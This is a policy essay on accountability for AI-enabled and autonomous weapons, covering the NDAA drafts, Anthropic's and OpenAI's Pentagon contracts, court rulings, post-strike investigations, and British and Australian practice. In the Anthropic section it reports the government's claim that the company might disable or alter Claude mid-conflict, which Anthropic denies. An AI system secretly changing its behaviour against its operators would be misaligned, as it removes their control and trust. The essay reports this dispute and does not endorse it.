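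Whether the rules would stop any weapon depends on how strictly officials read the requirement that people be able to intervene. A ship's missile-defence gun would pass, because a sailor can switch it off. A strict reading would rule out some of the weapons that armed forces most want. The radar-hunting Harpy would fail unless its maker added a way to call it back, and so might a drone that completes an attack after jamming cuts its link, even though a person chose its target.

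The drafters seem to have noticed this problem. The committee borrowed heavily from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill which says that the ability to supervise or stop a system guarantees human responsibility "when appropriate given system design". If this kind of wording became law, a company could design a weapon that nobody can stop and then argue that stopping it was never appropriate to the design. A better exception would allow a weapon to operate without a link only within tight limits on area, time and type of target.

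Basumallik and colleagues note that the text also does not mention the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still skip the review. An instruction to "maximize uses" also gives officials who want to field a doubtful weapon an argument that those who object lack. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) also finds important gaps in how Congress proposes to protect civilians.

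### The House bill and the December text

The House of Representatives took a different approach. Its bill would mostly tell the Pentagon to write better rules, while the Senate committee would write many of them itself. The table compares the two as they stood in committee:

| | House | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The Pentagon, which must update its policy within a year | Congress, which puts the main rules into law |
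| Human role | Procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends the use of force | Appropriate human judgement, with the means to supervise and intervene |
| Records | "Appropriate requirements" for auditing and tracing decisions | Records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| Failures | A programme to report, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities | A central repository that includes near misses |

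The House version is weaker on most points because a Pentagon that dislikes a safeguard could write an ineffective one and still comply. An early draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, requires only "realistic and combat-effective" ways for operators to intervene, a standard that can be interpreted broadly.

However, that draft has two good ideas. It explicitly covers software that develops targets or recommends attacks, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out, so an American counterpart of Lavender would need rules on approval, testing and records. It would also require reports to Congress twice a year until the end of 2032, listing the systems the Pentagon had approved, restricted or suspended, which would finally show whether the review process ever stops a system.

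The House passed its bill on July 22. The next day the Senate withdrew a motion to take up the committee's bill, according to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50 (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on December 8 and said the negotiators had worked from the committee's version and the House-passed bill. The House released a version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two sides had not yet settled everything.

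I could not establish whether the Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons survived in either version. The U.S. House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) does include a related section on the test office's deputy directors and the "availability of annual reports", probably because the office removed its old reports from its website. Both chambers still have to pass the same text, and the president has to sign it.

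### How Congress could enforce a law

If the rules became law and the Pentagon ignored them, Congress could not easily sue, because American judges usually refuse to hear such suits from individual members. Its best means of enforcement is to restrict the Pentagon's funds. In another field, for example, the section list of the Senate committee's own bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), includes a limit on the Air Force secretary's travel funds until Congress gets a briefing on a laboratory project.

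Congress could do the same for autonomous weapons, for example by withholding part of a drone programme's budget until the Pentagon delivers its test results. This would work better than a general duty to be careful, because members can more easily check whether a report has arrived than whether a lieutenant exercised appropriate judgement. But withholding money requires a majority, and members of a president's own party may not want to embarrass the president during a war.

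### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The American AI company Anthropic tried to limit military use of its model, Claude, by contract. It signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

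In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, dates the events that followed. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept the wording. It refused on February 26. Hegseth announced that he would treat Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and on March 3 he formally determined that using Claude in his department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

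In a public statement, Amodei said that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. He also said that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

The Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. In court, the government added that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a conflict if it thought the military had crossed the company's limits. Anthropic replied that it could not do this once the model was running on the military's systems.

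The two sides said they disagreed less about what Claude should do than about who should decide. That makes the Pentagon's position easier to understand, because no army wants to negotiate with a supplier in the middle of a battle. But if the Pentagon really had no plans for the uses Anthropic prohibited, the prohibitions would have hardly restricted it, at least at first.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had issued two designations under separate legal powers. On August 27 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that one designation was "arbitrary and capricious" and unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, according to *Anthropic Beat the Pentagon in Court* (Isenberg, 2026). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding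 that Claude posed a national-security risk of the kind covered by a 2018 law on government purchasing.

Neither court had to decide whether AI was fit to run an autonomous weapon. The September ruling supports the Pentagon's restrictions on using Claude, both by the Pentagon itself and by contractors working for it. The panel delayed the date its decision takes effect, and Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review, Press Rundown reports.

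### The OpenAI agreement

On the day Hegseth announced his action against Anthropic, its rival OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and published part of the contract to show how it had dealt with them.

The contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. It also prohibits using them to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restriction is worded like Anthropic's prohibition but may forbid very little, because Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement rather than human control.

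OpenAI said the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so that later changes would not loosen its terms. This helps guard against a weaker future directive, but it does not restrict uses that the 2023 directive already permits.

OpenAI relies more on technical limits. Its models run only in the cloud, which makes them unsuitable for a small drone that has lost its radio link, but they can still rank targets, plan attacks or send instructions to drones with working links. OpenAI also said its security-cleared staff would be involved and it would keep control of the models' safety systems. These arrangements could reveal misuse that a contract alone would not, but only if the staff can see enough of the military's work to recognise it.

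### Should suppliers set the limits?

A supplier has good reason to refuse a use its product is not ready for, because it usually knows the product's weaknesses better than the buyer does. A company that makes car engines, for example, can reasonably decline to sell them for aircraft. Contracts also have an advantage over internal policy, because the Pentagon cannot change them on its own.

The objection that nobody elected Anthropic's executives is serious. If companies could decide which lawful operations to support, a few executives might have more influence over a war than most members of Congress. The executives might also be wrong about the military facts, many of which are secret. And companies can change their terms for commercial reasons. Anthropic had already relaxed some of its terms, and a firm that needed money might relax the rest.

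The limits that companies set also cover only some weapons. The guidance software in many Ukrainian drones was developed from computer-vision programs that anyone can download, so no supplier can withhold it. Even for the most advanced models, one company's refusal has little effect if a competitor accepts the work.

I think companies should be free to refuse, and governments should be free to buy elsewhere. The penalty is the more troubling part of this case. A government that labels a company a security risk, rather than just changing supplier, also warns every other company not to argue. Judge Lin considered the penalty retaliation, while the appeals court considered it a permissible judgement about risk, and a military does have to be able to rely on its software in a war.

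Congress could make the argument largely unnecessary by deciding which uses are lawful. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) presents the bill partly as a response to the Pentagon's treatment of AI companies that insisted on safeguards. If the law prohibited a use, a contract allowing "any lawful use" would exclude it, whichever company won the contract.

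### Investigation after an attack

Outside checks before an attack will miss some mistakes, so somebody has to investigate afterwards. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce and investigate civilian harm. It assigned specialists to military commands and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to study past mistakes. Congress then passed a law requiring the centre. In 2025 the Pentagon began to dismantle this work, although the law still required the centre.

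The cuts matter for automated weapons because someone has to connect a death with a fault in the software. Suppose three families in different towns each report that a drone has struck a milk lorry. An investigator who sees only one report may treat the strike as an accident, but a central office that sees all three can investigate whether the drones mistake milk lorries for fuel trucks, and get the software changed before another lorry is hit.

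Inspectors general, the officials who audit and investigate government departments, are supposed to be more independent. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not order the government to reinstate anyone.

Investigators inside the military also tend to see events as the military does. On August 29, 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The operators had followed an aid worker's car for hours, believing he was preparing a bombing. The Air Force's inspector general found serious errors, including confirmation bias (the tendency to notice only what supports an existing belief), but no violation of the law of war, and the military punished nobody.

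That may have been the right legal conclusion, since the people involved seem to have believed they were preventing an attack. But the military first defended the strike, and admitted its mistake only after journalists traced the car's movements and identified the driver. Journalists are much less able to investigate a truck destroyed on a remote road than a car destroyed in a capital city, and the best evidence for the truck may be the weapon's own records.

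### Proving fault when software contributed

A military court can convict a soldier who kills a civilian deliberately or, in some cases, through gross carelessness. An honest and reasonable mistake is usually a defence. When software contributed to the mistake, a prosecutor has to show what information the software gave the soldier, whether the soldier had reason to doubt it, and whether anyone higher up knew the software was unreliable.

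Each person involved may have a reasonable defence. The operator trusted an approved system, the commander kept to its stated limits, the testers never saw the conditions in which it was used, and the engineers warned about errors in a document that few people read. Philosophers can argue that whoever launched the weapon is responsible, but a court needs proof about a particular person.

Statistics can show that a system is faulty without showing who died because of the fault. Suppose officials approve a drone that misidentifies 1% of civilian trucks, and it encounters 1,000 of them, so about 10 wrongful attacks are expected. If investigators find 20, the approved error rate is almost certainly wrong, because a drone that met it would make at least that many wrongful attacks in only about one in 300 such campaigns. But about half of the 20 attacks would have happened even at the approved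 rate, so no family could prove that its relative was among the extra victims.

In this example, punishing the operators of 20 separate drones would be pointless if they had all followed the rules. Investigators should instead ask who approved the error rate, who was supposed to notice that it had doubled, and why nobody withdrew the drone. Records of software versions and near misses, which the Senate committee's rules would require in some form, would make those questions easier to answer.

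Victims have had little success in American courts. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*, because the law protects the government from claims over combat in wartime, and the court extended that protection to the companies. American courts are therefore much more likely to hear a software company's dispute with the Pentagon than a claim by the family of someone the company's software helped to kill.

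Governments can compensate victims without a finding of fault. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability. Congress allows the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on voluntary payments for civilian harm, but the Pentagon has used little of it. A fund that paid whenever an automated weapon hit a civilian would help families who could never prove negligence. Taking the money from the budget of the programme that bought the weapon would also give officials a reason to reduce errors.

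### Britain and Australia

British ministers face many of the same temptations, and Parliament has less control over their weapons policy than Congress has over the Pentagon's. *Proceed with Caution*, a House of Lords committee's December 2023 report on AI in weapons, found that the government's practice had not matched its promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible". The committee wanted an official definition of autonomous weapons, human control throughout a weapon's life, an international effort to keep AI out of nuclear command, and a bigger role for Parliament.

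The government's reply in February 2024 repeated its commitment to human control of nuclear weapons but declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons. A Lords committee can make ministers explain themselves in public, but it cannot make them change the policy. Parliament could change it through legislation. It has to renew the law governing the armed forces every five years, which gives members a regular opportunity to add rules on automated weapons.

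British courts have been more willing than American ones to examine military equipment. In 2003 a British tank in Iraq fired on another by mistake and killed two soldiers. Relatives of the dead and soldiers who survived argued that the Ministry of Defence should have provided better technology and training for recognising friendly vehicles. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the Supreme Court allowed the negligence claims to go ahead. A similar claim could force the ministry to disclose how it tested an automated weapon. But a 2021 law prevents most claims for deaths and injuries in overseas operations after six years, and that limit may be too short if the evidence is secret software.

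Australia adopted a defence AI policy in March 2026. Because it is a policy, not an act of parliament, it has the same basic weakness as Directive 3000.09. Australia and Britain must also, by treaty, review the legality of new weapons. A defence minister cannot simply waive this duty, although no international body checks the reviews.

Australia's best example of accountability did not involve AI. The inspector-general of its armed forces spent four years investigating special forces' conduct in Afghanistan, and in 2020 reported credible information about 39 unlawful killings. The government then created a separate office to work with the police on criminal cases, and in 2023 prosecutors charged a former soldier with murder. This took far too long for the victims' families, but it shows that an internal investigator can expose serious crimes when the government provides time and access, then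 passes the evidence to somebody outside the military.
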